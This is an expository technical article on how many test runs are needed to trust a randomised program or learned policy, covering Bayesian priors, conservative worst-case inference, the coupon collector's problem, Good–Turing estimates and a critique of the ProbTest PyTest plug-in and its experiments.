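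Suppose a policy is either flawless or fails each run with probability p = 0.01. A flawless policy always passes a test of 299 runs, and a faulty one passes with probability 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495. If 500 out of 1,000 policies are faulty, about 25 of them pass along with the 500 flawless ones, so about 5% of the 525 that pass are faulty. If 900 of the 1,000 are faulty, about 45 of them pass along with the 100 flawless ones, so about 31% of the 145 that pass are faulty.

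In general, if π is the prior probability that the policy is faulty, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{faulty}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{\pi\,(1-p)^k}{\pi\,(1-p)^k + (1-\pi)}$$

| Prior probability of a fault | After 299 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 99% | 83% |

A team could reasonably start with a 90% prior that a policy is faulty if nine of the last ten policies from the same training set-up were faulty. It would then need 512 clean runs to bring that probability down to 5%.

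The calculation is easier in odds (the probability that the policy is faulty divided by the probability that it is not). A clean test multiplies the odds by (1 − p)^k, whatever they were before. This factor, the likelihood ratio, is the test's contribution to the answer.

The example makes the test look more informative because it compares the faulty policy with a perfect one. Kaur compares a failure rate of 0.01 with an acceptable rate of 0.005. A policy with the acceptable rate will also often fail the test, so a pass is weaker evidence that the policy is acceptable. The likelihood ratio after 299 clean runs becomes (0.99/0.995)^299, which is 0.22 instead of 0.05. An even prior then leaves an 18% chance that the policy is the worse of the two, and a 90% prior leaves a 67% chance. Changing the odds by a factor of ten takes 458 clean runs, compared with 230 when the alternative is a perfect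 policy. The strength of the evidence therefore also depends on the failure rate the tester considers acceptable.

Kaur's rule is to deploy only if the odds of a fault are at most 1/L, where L is how many times worse it is to deploy a faulty system than to delay unnecessarily. If L is 100, the flawless-or-faulty example requires 459 clean runs with an even prior and 677 with a 90% prior probability of a fault. For the same L, Kaur's own comparison requires 915 with an even prior, and about ten times as many for each tenfold drop in the violation rate.

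A tester who distrusts priors can report the run count and the upper bound, and let readers supply their own priors. The statement "a policy with p = 0.01 would have failed this test 95% of the time" is true whatever prior a reader holds. But whoever decides on deployment must judge whether this policy is faulty, and will use a prior to do so, even if only implicitly.

### Starting from a uniform prior

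Most policies are not limited to two possible values of p. A common way to handle this is to treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first. After k clean runs, the probability density at p is then proportional to (1 − p)^k, and the chance that p is still above the threshold is

$$P(p>p^{*}\mid k\text{ clean runs}) = (1-p^{*})^{k+1}$$

This is the clean-test formula with one extra run. A tester with a uniform prior needs 298 clean runs, rather than 299, to be 95% sure that p is at most 0.01. The near-match helps explain why the loose reading of a passed test seems to work, and for someone with this prior the reading is correct.

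Under the same prior, the chance that the next run violates the property after k clean runs is 1/(k + 2), or 1 in 301 when k is 299. The chance that the next m runs are all clean is (k + 1)/(k + m + 1), so after 299 clean runs the chance of another 299 is almost exactly one half.

Hardly anyone believes the uniform prior, which puts half its weight on policies that violate the property in most of their runs and 99% on faulty policies, those with p above 0.01. The clean runs reduce that 99% chance of a fault to about 5%, whereas in the two-value example they reduced it only to 83%. The results differ because the uniform prior spreads the faulty policies over values such as 0.2 or 0.7, which a few clean runs eliminate, and puts very little weight just above 0.01, where faults are hard to detect. In that respect it is quite optimistic. It also gives no weight to p being exactly zero, so no number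 of clean runs could convince a tester who uses it that a policy never violates the property.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) raises a different kind of objection. Statisticians have several priors meant to express ignorance, and these give different limits when the event has never happened. One standard alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight near 0 and 1. After 299 clean runs it gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.0064, compared with 0.0099 for the uniform prior. More extreme versions can bring the limit as close to zero as one likes, so Winkler and colleagues conclude that the choice of prior can't be considered objective.

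They recommend using real prior knowledge instead. In their example, an old contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk. If doctors expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and are 95% sure that it is at most five times as risky, the limit falls to 0.11%. The weakness of this method is that it assumes the new agent resembles the old one. For a retrained policy, the analogous assumption would be that it behaves much like its predecessor, but separately trained policies can differ a good deal.

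Winkler and colleagues also warn against using a cautious upper bound in another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while using an average based on what experts knew about the test put it at 5.3%, so the cautious limit made the danger look smaller. A tester could make the same mistake by assuming the highest plausible false-positive rate for an automatic checker that has never flagged a harmless run, which would make a real violation easier to dismiss.

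### Worst-case priors

Software engineers who assess nuclear protection systems and other safety-critical programs have worked on this problem for decades. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* argues that an assessor can't realistically state a full prior distribution, but can state a few partial beliefs, such as the probability that the software has no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference gives the least favourable result that any prior consistent with these beliefs would produce.

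Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, study an assessor who states only the probability that the software is fault-free. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a policy is flawless and has no opinion about how bad it is otherwise. The policy passes 299 runs, and the tester wants to know the chance that the next 299 will be clean too. Let q be the chance that the policy, if faulty, passes 299 runs. The answer is then

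$$\frac{0.5+0.5\,q^{2}}{0.5+0.5\,q} = \frac{1+q^{2}}{1+q}$$

A fault with q close to 0 would almost certainly have shown up in the test, while one with q close to 1 is so rare that it will probably stay hidden for another 299 runs. The chance of another 299 clean runs is lowest, at 83%, when q = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41, which corresponds to p of about 0.003. If the tester initially gives the policy only a 10% chance of being flawless, the minimum is 48%.

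Strigini (2023) explains in a set of slides that even if a system belongs to the "unlucky 10%", a long safe record means it cannot be very bad. A deployment can go well either because the policy is flawless or because its fault is rare, so the required test is much shorter than in the prior-free calculation. With a 50% prior on flawlessness, about five clean test runs per deployed run are enough for a 95% chance of a clean deployment. The earlier table required 58, and the reduction comes entirely from the 50% prior.

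The method can also require far more clean runs than a uniform prior does, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) show in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean runs give about a 99% chance that the next 46 will be clean. The paper then keeps only the weight the uniform prior puts on each of three ranges of p: below one in a million, between that and one in ten thousand, and above one in ten thousand. The worst prior with these weights requires 46,861 clean runs for the same claim. With other cut-off points and longer predictions, the count ranges from about 39,000 to 52,000, roughly ten times the uniform figure. In the 46,861-run case, the worst prior puts nearly all its weight on a single violation probability of about 0.00024, which is low enough that every test run could be clean but high enough to put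 the next 46 in doubt.

No one holds a belief like that, so a natural objection is that the method is too conservative. The thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* acknowledges that some of its results are very conservative and suggests ways to soften them, but adds that others may serve as a warning to engineers and regulators who rely on looser reasoning. Salako and Muhammad instead argue that an extreme result shows the assessor's stated beliefs are too weak to exclude an unpleasant possibility, and that the remedy is better evidence. That seems fair, but the difficulty is then finding that evidence. For conventional software, they list detailed analysis of the code, the quality of the development process and successful use elsewhere. A neural-network policy has no comparable code to inspect, so a claim that it has a 50% chance of being flawless would need some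 other support.

If the tester states only a starting probability that the policy is flawless, no number of clean runs can raise the worst-case value of that probability, because a fault could always be too rare for the test to detect. Clean runs do improve predictions about a fixed number of future runs, as in the example above.

A single violation proves that the policy is not flawless. If the tester has specified nothing else about p, the worst-case chance that future runs will be clean drops to zero. To avoid this, the tester needs evidence that even a faulty policy is unlikely to be very bad. Teams often respond to a violation by fixing the fault and restarting the count from zero. As Salako and Muhammad recount, Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. With a uniform prior, one failure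 then raises the number of runs needed for the 46-run claim from 4,602 to 9,229.

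## The coupon collector's problem: seeing every kind of outcome

A clean test can stop at the first violation, which is enough to reject a policy but not to find all its faults. The delivery robot has ten distinct faults, each occurring in 1% of runs and never two in the same run. Since 10% of all runs fail, it takes ten runs on average to see the first failure. A team that wants to fix all ten faults before retraining must see each one, and the last few take far longer to appear than the first.

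The coupon collector's problem takes its name from people who keep buying packets until they own every card in a set. The problem is to find how many random draws it takes to see each of N kinds of item at least once. In testing, a draw is a run and a kind is a type of outcome, such as a failure mode or a traffic situation. Some draws can be blanks, like the 90% of runs in which the robot does nothing wrong.

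### The average number of draws

Take N equally likely kinds and no blanks. The first draw always shows something new. Once the collector has i kinds, the next draw shows a new one with probability (N − i)/N, so the average wait for it is N/(N − i) draws. Adding up the waits gives

$$E[T] = \frac{N}{N}+\frac{N}{N-1}+\dots+\frac{N}{1} = N\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N\right) = N H_N$$

where T is the number of draws needed and H_N, the sum in brackets, is the N-th harmonic number. Seeing all six faces of a die takes 6 × 2.45 = 14.7 rolls on average. With blanks, where each kind has probability p, the same argument gives H_N/p. The robot's ten faults therefore take 293 runs on average, and the wait for the last one accounts for 100 of them.

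Unequal probabilities only increase the average number of draws needed to see every kind. *Times to exhaust finite distributions when sampling with replacement* (MacIver, 2018) reports that, when there are no blanks, this average is at least N·H_N and at most the sum of the values 1/p_i. Two equally likely kinds take three draws on average, while two kinds with probabilities 0.01 and 0.99 take about 100.

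The average number of runns needed to see every fault doesn't bound the chance of missing one. If the team stops at the average, 293 runs, there is a 42% chance that it has missed at least one of the ten faults. To keep that chance at or below ε, the team needs a k for which P(T > k) ≤ ε, where P(T > k) is the probability that at least one fault is still unseen after k runs. For the robot, this probability first falls below 5% at 526 runs.

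### The exact tail probability

With two faults of probabilities p₁ and p₂ that never occur in the same run, the collection is incomplete after k runs if either fault is missing. The chance of missing the first is (1 − p₁)^k, and the chance of missing the second is (1 − p₂)^k. Adding them counts the cases where both are missing twice, so one copy has to come off again:

$$P(T>k) = (1-p_1)^k+(1-p_2)^k-(1-p_1-p_2)^k$$

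For faults that occur in 1% and 2% of runs, the probability of missing at least one of them after 299 runs is 0.0495 + 0.0024 − 0.0001 = 0.0518. Four more runs bring it below 0.05. If both faults occur in 1% of runs, the required number of runs rises to 366. A second fault adds many runs only if it is about as rare as the first.

The same correction works for any number of kinds. Add the chances of missing each one, subtract the chances of missing each pair, add back the chances of missing each group of three, and so on. This is the inclusion–exclusion principle:

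$$P(T>k)=\sum_{\emptyset\ne J\subseteq\{1,\dots,N\}}(-1)^{|J|+1}\,(1-P_J)^k,\qquad P_J=\sum_{j\in J}p_j$$

J runs over all the groups of kinds, |J| is the size of a group and P_J is the chance that a single run shows some member of it. There are 2^N − 1 groups, more than a million for 20 kinds. When all the probabilities are equal, groups of the same size contribute the same amount and only N different terms remain. For five faults of probability 0.01, the formula becomes

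$$5(0.99)^k-10(0.98)^k+10(0.97)^k-5(0.96)^k+(0.95)^k$$

This is 0.0501 at k = 456 and 0.0496 at k = 457, so the tester needs 457 runs, compared with 299 for a single fault.

### The union bound

A much simpler formula comes from keeping only the first step. The union bound says that the chance of at least one of several bad events is at most the sum of their chances, however the events are related. Here the bad events are the missing kinds. If p_min is the probability of the rarest kind, each is missing with probability at most (1 − p_min)^k, and therefore

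$$P(T>k)\le\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^k\le N(1-p_{\min})^k\le N e^{-p_{\min}k}$$

Setting the last expression to ε gives

$$k\ge\frac{\ln(N/\varepsilon)}{p_{\min}}$$

For the five faults, this comes to 461 runs, or 459 if we skip the final step of replacing (1 − p_min)^k with the exponential. The table uses the more precise version, with ε = 0.05 and faults that each occur in 1% of runs and never together.

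| Number of faults | Average runs to see all | Exact count for 95% | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 299 | 299 |
| 2 | 150 | 366 | 368 |
| 5 | 228 | 457 | 459 |
| 10 | 293 | 526 | 528 |
| 20 | 360 | 594 | 597 |
| 100 | 519 | 754 | 757 |

The bound is this close because its only error comes from cases where two or more kinds are missing, and these are rare once each kind is unlikely to be missing. Let S be the sum of each kind's chance of being missing. If no two kinds can occur in the same run, the exact chance that at least one is missing lies between S − S²/2 and S. For S = 0.05, the range is 0.0488 to 0.05.

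The number of runs needed grows only logarithmically with the number of kinds, so a hundred kinds of fault take only two and a half times as many runs as one. The probability of the rarest kind, p_min, has a much larger effect, since halving it doubles the number of runs needed.

Using p_min for every kind can overestimate the number of runs needed when the probabilities differ. If one fault occurs in 1% of runs and nine others in 5% each, the formula with p_min gives 528 runs. Adding up the ten separate terms (1 − p_i)^k shows that 299 are enough, because after 299 runs the nine common faults together add only 0.000002 to the chance of missing a fault.

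### Two outcomes give the clean-test formula

With a single behavioural property, the two kinds are violations, with probability p, and clean runs, with probability 1 − p. There are no blanks, so the last term of the two-kind formula is zero and

$$P(T>k)=(1-p)^k+p^k$$

The extra term p^k is the chance that every run is a violation. With p = 0.01 and k = 299 it is 10⁻⁵⁹⁸, so the formula gives the same count as the clean test. Christensen and colleagues base their run counts on the coupon collector's problem, but for one property with a small violation probability, the theory adds nothing to (1 − p)^k. The theory becomes useful when the runs must include every one of several outcomes.

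### Several properties checked on the same runs

Testers often check several properties on each run. Whether this requires more runs depends on what they want to conclude. Suppose they check five properties, each with a threshold of p\* = 0.01. If the policy passes only when no run breaks any of them, 299 runs are still enough. A policy that breaks one property with probability 0.01 per run passes with probability at most 0.99²⁹⁹, however many other properties they check.

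Reaching a separate verdict on each property takes more runs. Suppose the tester lists which of the five properties had no violations and wants the whole list to be right. If the policy violates each property in 1% of runs, and never two in the same run, there is a 22% chance that at least one property shows no violation in 299 runs and is listed by mistake. The union bound shows that 459 runs are enough to bring this chance below 5%.

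The bound needs no information about how the properties are related, so the figure of 459 runs holds in every case. In Frozen Lake, for example, two of the violations are mutually exclusive, because a run cannot both fall into a hole within 100 steps and take more than 100 steps to reach a terminal state. At the other extreme, five properties might always fail together, in which case 299 runs would expose them all.

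*Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (Chi, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) studies mathematical models of network protocols and distributed algorithms in which some quantities, such as the rate of packet loss, are uncertain. Each draw is a random choice of values for these quantities rather than a run of a policy. A model checker, a program that computes whether a model satisfies a formal requirement, then determines which requirements fail at those values. The failures partly overlap, so one draw can expose several of them.

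The exact formula still works if P_J becomes the chance that one draw exposes at least one requirement in the group J. Overlap makes this smaller than the sum of the separate probabilities. Estimating it for every group is a lot of work, so Chi and colleagues also derive a stopping certificate that needs only the separate probabilities:

$$E[R_k]=\sum_{j=1}^{M}w_j(1-q_j)^k$$

Here M is the number of requirements, q_j is the chance that one draw exposes requirement j, and w_j is a severity weight between 0 and 1. R_k is the weighted number of requirements still unexposed after k draws. The tester stops at the first k for which the expected value of R_k is at or below a chosen target. Overlap between requirements does not affect this expected value, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent.

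The certificate limits an expected count, which is not in general an error probability. If every weight is 1, the union bound guarantees that an expected count of 0.1 means at most a 10% chance that anything is missing. This does not hold for smaller weights, because a requirement with weight 0.1 could be certain to stay hidden while the score never exceeded 0.1.

Chi and colleagues give a separate formula for converting the certificate into a probability, based on a variance bound, but it can be weaker than the union bound. For two requirements of weight 1, each missed with probability 0.05, their formula bounds the chance of missing at least one at 19%, while the union bound gives 10%.

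The certificate was tested on ten protocol models with a total of 28 requirements, all of weight 1, and a target of 0.1. It required 9 to 13 draws, while the estimated average number needed to expose all the requirements was 2.6 to 4.5. In 64 repetitions of ten draws on each model, the average number of unexposed requirements ranged from 0 to 0.094 and was always below the certified limit for that model. The draw counts are small because failures were common, with each requirement failing in 34% to 45% of the sampled settings. For failures that occur in 1% of draws, the same formula would give a count in the hundreds.

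The certificate also saved few draws over a simpler rule that gives each requirement an equal share of the allowed error. The simpler rule needed one more draw for four of the models and the same number for the other six. In an artificial example with 16 requirements of unequal probability, the certificate needed 36 draws and the simpler rule needed 46, but the two needed the same number when the probabilities were equal.

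Statements about upper limits also have to share the error probability. To check how often their method overlooks a real violation, Chi and colleagues drew 256 new settings and made three statements about each of the 28 requirements, dividing a total error probability of 0.025 among the 84 statements. Twenty-seven requirements had no oversights, which gives each of them an upper limit of 3.1% on the oversight rate. If they had made only one statement, the same 256 clean draws would have given a limit of 1.4%, roughly half as high.

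### Faults in ordinary software

Software testers used the coupon model well before these applications. In *Formal analysis of the effectiveness and predictability of random testing*, Arcuri, Iqbal and Briand (2010) treated each test case as a draw and each target, such as a particular fault, as a coupon. They studied how long randomly generated tests take on average to reach a set of targets, and how similar the results would be if the testing were repeated. They concluded that random testing is more effective and predictable than people had thought.

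In *The Search for the Laws of Automatic Random Testing* (2012), Furia, Meyer and colleagues compared this model with data from testing 42 Eiffel classes (program modules), with an average of about two million test cases per session. For most classes, the number of distinct faults found grew roughly like a polynomial in the logarithm of the number of tests. The coupon model would produce such a curve if each fault were, say, ten times rarer than the one before, because each new fault would then take about ten times as many tests to find.

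If a policy's failure modes are spread out in the same way, the number of runs needed can still rise sharply despite the mild effect of N in the union bound, because each additional kind also lowers p_min. For example, if the most common fault occurs in 1% of runs and each later one is ten times rarer, the fifth occurs once in a million runs and takes about three million runs to find with 95% probability.

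The evidence for this pattern is limited. In 38 Java classes, the curves more often levelled off, and other formulas usually fitted better. Furia and colleagues also point out that their tests were not independent draws, because the testing tool builds new test cases from objects that earlier ones created. The first test can therefore only create an object, and the chance of hitting a given fault changes during the session.

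### Types of driving scenario

Developers of automated cars have used the same mathematics to decide when they have collected enough road data. Their simulated tests cover a catalogue of scenario types, such as a lane change or another car cutting in, but the catalogue may be incomplete. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) count how often each known type appears in recorded drives and add one imaginary, unseen type, to which they assign a probability p_new. They then simulate how many samples it takes to see every type, including the imaginary one. If the real data set is larger than that and no new type has appeared, they stop collecting.

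They tried four sets of type frequencies, three invented and one based on American road data. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the method to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. A neural network sorted three-second scenes into catalogues of 64, 128 or 253 categories. With p_new = 0.001 and a 95% chance of seeing every type, the two studies arrived at these counts:

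| Data | Known types | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, invented | 15 | 2,991 |
| Motorway, invented | 45 | 3,001 |
| City, from American data | 6 | 3,063 |
| City, invented | 30 | 46,007 |
| highD | 64 | 3,853 |
| highD | 128 | 29,986 |
| highD | 253 | 35,773 |

Hauer and colleagues concluded that the number of known types hardly matters, while Roßberg and colleagues found that more categories need more data and describe this as a contradiction. The rarest type explains both results. In the first three rows, the imaginary type is the rarest, so the count is close to the 2,995 runs of a clean test with p\* = 0.001. The invented city data contain types as rare as 0.0001, which largely determine the count. Splitting the highD scenes more finely has a similar effect because it creates rarer categories. A category with one example among the 9,841 training scenes has an estimated frequency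 of about 0.0001 and needs about 29,500 samples by itself.

These large counts include the runs needed to see the known rare types again. Developers do not need to see them again, because they already have examples of them.

Simulation also introduces errors that a formula would avoid. Inclusion–exclusion gives an analytical solution for the tail, although for 46 types it has about 70 trillion terms. Hauer and colleagues say that no analytical solution exists, and therefore use simulation. The union bound is easy to calculate and almost as accurate as inclusion–exclusion. With p_new = 0.00001, it gives 299,572 samples for both motorway data sets, where all the known types are far more common. The published simulations give 332,544 and 333,595, about 11% too many. Both would be nearly right for a probability of 0.000009, so rounding may be the cause. For the highD data, a full simulation would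 have needed trillions of repetitions, so Roßberg and colleagues stopped at 100,000 and describe their results as approximate.

The choice of data limits the conclusion, however much data is collected. Hauer and colleagues note that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal the scenarios that occur in the mountains. The list of scenario types also depends on the method used to classify scenes, as the three highD catalogues show.

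### When the number of kinds is unknown

Adding one imaginary type protects against missing one particular type. If ten unseen types each had probability 0.001, there would be a 40% chance that 2,991 samples missed at least one of them. A tester who does not know how many kinds exist, but is willing to ignore those with a probability below p_min, can use the fact that at most 1/p_min mutually exclusive kinds can be that common. Replacing N in the union bound with 1/p_min gives

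$$k\ge\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\ln\frac{1}{p_{\min}\,\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.05, this is 761 runs for p_min = 0.01 and 9,904 for p_min = 0.001. These counts hold however many kinds of outcome there are, and each is between 2.5 and 3.5 times the clean-test count.

If p_min is unknown too, no number of runs can guarantee a complete list, because some kinds may be too rare to have appeared.

Brunskill and Li (2015), in *The Online Coupon-Collector Problem and Its Application to Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how much this ignorance harms a learning agent. Their agent faces a long series of tasks of an unknown number of kinds, such as working with people who have different preferences about how a robot should behave. It can explore a task thoroughly, which incurs a large loss but shows whether the kind is new, or rely on what it knows, which incurs a small loss unless the kind is new.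 If it knows p_min, it can explore only the first tasks, with their number set by a formula like the one above. Its extra loss then grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks.

Without p_min, it can never safely stop exploring. Brunskill and Li let it explore the t-th task with probability 1/√t, which comes to about 2,000 explorations in the first million tasks. The extra loss grows with the square root of the number of tasks, and they prove that no method can guarantee slower growth. A tester without p_min would also have to keep looking for new kinds of failure, though less and less often.

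### Estimating the probability of unseen kinds

A tester who cannot establish that the list is complete can still ask how likely the next run is to show something that is not on it. The Good–Turing estimate answers this with very little calculation. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in k runs, the estimated total probability of all unseen kinds is

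$$\hat{U}=\frac{f_1}{k}$$

To see why, suppose we remove one of the k runs at random. Its outcome is of a kind not seen in the other k − 1 runs exactly when that kind appears once in the whole set, which has probability f₁/k. On average, the estimate therefore equals the unseen probability after k − 1 runs, and it overstates the unseen probability after k runs by at most 1/k.

For the delivery robot with ten faults of 1% each, the average unseen probability after 293 runs and the average Good–Turing estimate are both 0.53%. The estimate from a single test is much less precise. If two faults are missing, their total probability is 2%, but the estimate is 0 if none of the other faults appeared exactly once, and 0.3% if one did. An estimate of zero means only that every kind of outcome seen so far has appeared at least twice.

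A safer check uses new runs. The tester fixes the list of known kinds of outcome, then runs an ordinary clean test in which any outcome not on the list counts as a violation. If the total probability of unlisted kinds were 1% or more, 299 new runs would include at least one of them with 95% probability. The runs that produced the list cannot be used for this check, because every kind they contain is already on it. If a new kind appears, the tester has to extend the list and start another set of 299 runs.

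Both methods measure only the total probability of the outcomes not yet seen. If that total is 1%, the unseen outcomes could be a single fault that occurs once in a hundred runs or a thousand faults that each occur once in 100,000 runs. Neither method measures how much harm any of these faults would do.

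## ProbTest: run counts computed automatically for black-box tests

A unit test runs a small piece of code on a fixed input and fails if an assertion (a yes-or-no statement about the result) is false. One run is enough for code that always returns the same result. Christensen and colleagues write that for code that makes random choices, testers tend to pick an arbitrary number of repetitions and hope that any bug shows up. Their method, ProbTest, calculates the number from a threshold and an error probability, so the tester doesn't have to use the formula.

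### Inputs and assertion coverage

The tester gives ProbTest a program with a fixed input, an assertion, a threshold p\* and an error probability ε. When the test is of a policy, the program plays one run and returns a record of it, and the assertion is the behavioural property. ProbTest treats the program as a black box, so the randomness can come from the policy or the environment. The program must finish, because ProbTest checks the assertion only at the end, but a limit on the number of steps ensures this. The verdict applies only to the chosen input, such as one particular map.

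Christensen and colleagues call the goal of the repetition "assertion coverage". Let T be the number of runs it takes for the assertion to be true at least once and false at least once. A test achieves assertion coverage with probability 1 − ε after k runs if

$$P(T>k)<\varepsilon$$

No number of runs can literally achieve this for a flawless program, because its assertion is never false and T is therefore infinite. ProbTest avoids this problem by calculating the distribution of T from the tester's threshold p\* instead of the program's unknown p. The guarantee therefore covers only programs that violate the assertion with probability p\* or more. The paper's introduction states a broader guarantee, that ProbTest triggers a failure with probability 1 − ε if the program has a bug.

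### The algorithm and the plug-in

In simplified Python, the whole method is:

```
k = 2
while (1 - p)**k + p**k >= eps:
    k = k + 1

for i in range(k):
    result = run_program(program_input)
    if not assertion(result):
        return "fail"
return "pass"
```

The first three lines find the run count. The expression in the `while` line is P(T > k) for two outcomes, with the tester's threshold as `p`. The loop tries k = 2, 3, 4 and so on until the expression drops below ε. For a small threshold, the result is the clean-test count. A logarithm would give that count in one step, but the search takes less than two seconds for counts of around ten million.

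The second loop runs the program and checks the assertion each time. It stops and reports a failure at the first violation. If all k runs satisfy the assertion, the program passes.

Christensen and colleagues treat every failure as the discovery of a bug, although it can also be a false alarm.

Christensen and colleagues implemented ProbTest as a plug-in for PyTest, a widely used tool for unit-testing Python programs. The tester writes ordinary PyTest tests and specifies the two probabilities. The plug-in calculates k, runs the tests one after another, each up to k times, and stops as soon as one fails. They have published the code and the results of all their experiments.

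### A random walk of twenty steps

The worked example is a program that starts at position 0 and takes 20 steps, each equally likely to go up or down by one. The unit test asserts that the final position is below 10. To require that the program behave correctly in 99% of runs, the tester sets p\* = 0.01. With ε = 0.02, ProbTest computes a run count of 390.

The exact violation probability is easy to calculate in this case. The walk ends at 10 or higher if at least 15 of the 20 steps go up, so

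$$p=\frac{\binom{20}{15}+\binom{20}{16}+\dots+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}}=\frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 0.0207$$

This is twice what the requirement allows, and 390 runs will almost certainly expose it. However, the code checks a different property from the one Christensen and colleagues state, which is that the walk must not end more than 10 steps from the origin. The position after 20 steps is always even, so their requirement rules out walks that end at 12 or higher and walks that end at −12 or lower.

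| What counts as a violation | Violation probability | Chance that a 390-run test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ending at 10 or higher (the code) | 0.0207 | 99.97% |
| Ending higher than 10 | 0.0059 | 90% |
| Ending more than 10 steps away, up or down | 0.0118 | 99% |

Under the second wording the program meets the 1% requirement, yet it still fails the test nine times out of ten.

Christensen and colleagues also show how a tester who knows the program could choose the threshold. Since each step goes up with probability 1/2, they estimate the chance of ending beyond 10 as 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001, which leads to 4,004 runs. But 1/2¹⁰ is the chance that ten particular steps all go up. The walk can reach 10 in many other ways, and the true probability for the assertion in the code is about 21 times as high.

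This mistake does little harm, because it makes the threshold too low. The test ends at the first violation, which comes after 48 runs on average. With the correct probability, ProbTest would have required 188 runs, and runs beyond that number are needed only if the program has no violations, for example after a fix.

Christensen and colleagues calculated how much the chance of a miss increases when the tester guesses too high, setting the threshold to 1 + φ times the true violation probability. The increase was not visible at φ = 0.01. They report an increase of about ten percentage points at φ = 1.12 when ε is 0.01, and at φ = 1.67 when ε is 0.001. The exact increases are 10.4 and 7.4 points. With the smaller ε, a tester can therefore guess 2.67 times the true value and still miss the bug less than 8% of the time. This takes about 50% more runs than ε = 0.01.

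### Eight bugs in a skip list

The first set of experiments used a skip list, which stores sorted items so that a program can find them quickly. Every item is in the bottom layer, and some also appear in sparser layers above it, which let a search jump over many items at once. When the program inserts an item, it tosses a coin repeatedly, copying the item one layer up after each heads, until it gets tails or reaches the top. The same insertions can therefore produce different lists.

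Christensen and colleagues wrote 26 unit tests for a skip list with three layers and then injected eight bugs. One bug makes the program ignore a request to delete an item that is in the top layer. The bugs form four pairs, which need at least one, two, three and four insertions to appear. In each pair, one bug appears only if every item has reached the top layer, while the other affects several of the possible lists.

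An item reaches the top layer with probability 1/4, so all R items do so with probability (1/4)^R. No list is less likely than this, and Christensen and colleagues used this probability as the threshold, with ε = 0.05. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times:

| Insertions | Threshold p\* | Runs per test | Bug that appears in one list: found | Bug that affects several lists: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
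| 1 | 0.25 | 11 | 100% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 47 | 95.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.0156 | 191 | 99.7% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.0039 | 767 | 96.0% | 100% |

Without injected bugs, ProbTest reported no failures. (The last run count would be 766 if they had not rounded 1/256 to 0.0039.)

ProbTest found every bug at least 95% of the time, as guaranteed. Christensen and colleagues attribute the two lowest rates, 95.5% and 96.0%, to how rarely those bugs appear. But the one-list bug at three insertions is rarer than the one-list bug at two, and ProbTest found the rarer bug 99.7% of the time. A more likely explanation is that more than one of the 26 tests can expose it. Each test gets its own 191 runs, and two independent tests that each catch the bug 95% of the time would together catch it about 99.8% of the time.

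The skip list is a favourable case because the tester can calculate the probability of the rarest list and choose a threshold to match. Testers of a trained policy seldom know the probability of its rarest behaviour.

Christensen and colleagues also say they chose the threshold to ensure that the tests try every possible list at least once, but 767 runs are too few for that. Four insertions can produce 81 different lists, 16 of which have the minimum probability of 1/256, and 767 runs have only about a 40% chance of producing all 81. A 95% chance would take about 1,470 runs. The count is too low because ProbTest applies the coupon collector's formula to the two results of the assertion rather than to the 81 lists. The 767 runs do give each list at least a 95% chance of appearing, which is enough to catch any single bug with that probability.

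### Policies on small grids

For the reinforcement-learning experiments, Christensen and colleagues used Q-learning, which keeps a table with one value for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest value, except when it occasionally explores at random. They trained agents on Frozen Lake boards of 4×4 and 7×7 cells and on Cliff Walking. In Gymnasium's version of Cliff Walking, the agent crosses a 48-cell grid with a cliff along one edge, and stepping off the cliff sends it back to the start.

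On the lake, they tested whether the agent falls into a hole (p\* = 0.01, 299 runs) and whether it takes too long to reach a terminal state (p\* = 0.001, 2,995 runs). On the cliff, they tested whether it survives 30 steps without a fall (p\* = 0.001, 2,995 runs). The error probability was always 0.05. They estimated the violation probability of each trained policy from 100,000 runs, then repeated the whole ProbTest procedure 100 times. The following are some of their results:

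| Task and violation | Training episodes | Estimated violation probability | ProbTest failures in 100 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 lake, falls into a hole | 10 | 0.530 | 100 |
| 4×4 lake, falls into a hole | 30 | 0.016 | 100 |
| 4×4 lake, falls into a hole | 100 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 4×4 lake, takes too long | 30 | 0.715 | 100 |
| 4×4 lake, takes too long | 80 | 0.001 | 99 |
| 7×7 lake, falls into a hole | 15,000 | 0.012 | 99 |
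| 7×7 lake, takes too long | 25,000 | 0.060 | 100 |
| Cliff Walking, falls | 25,000 | 0.007 | 100 |

The evaluation covered 31 combinations of task, property and training length. In 22 of them the policy had a measurable violation rate, and ProbTest reported a failure in at least 99 of the 100 repetitions. In the other nine the estimated rate was 0.000, and ProbTest never reported a failure.

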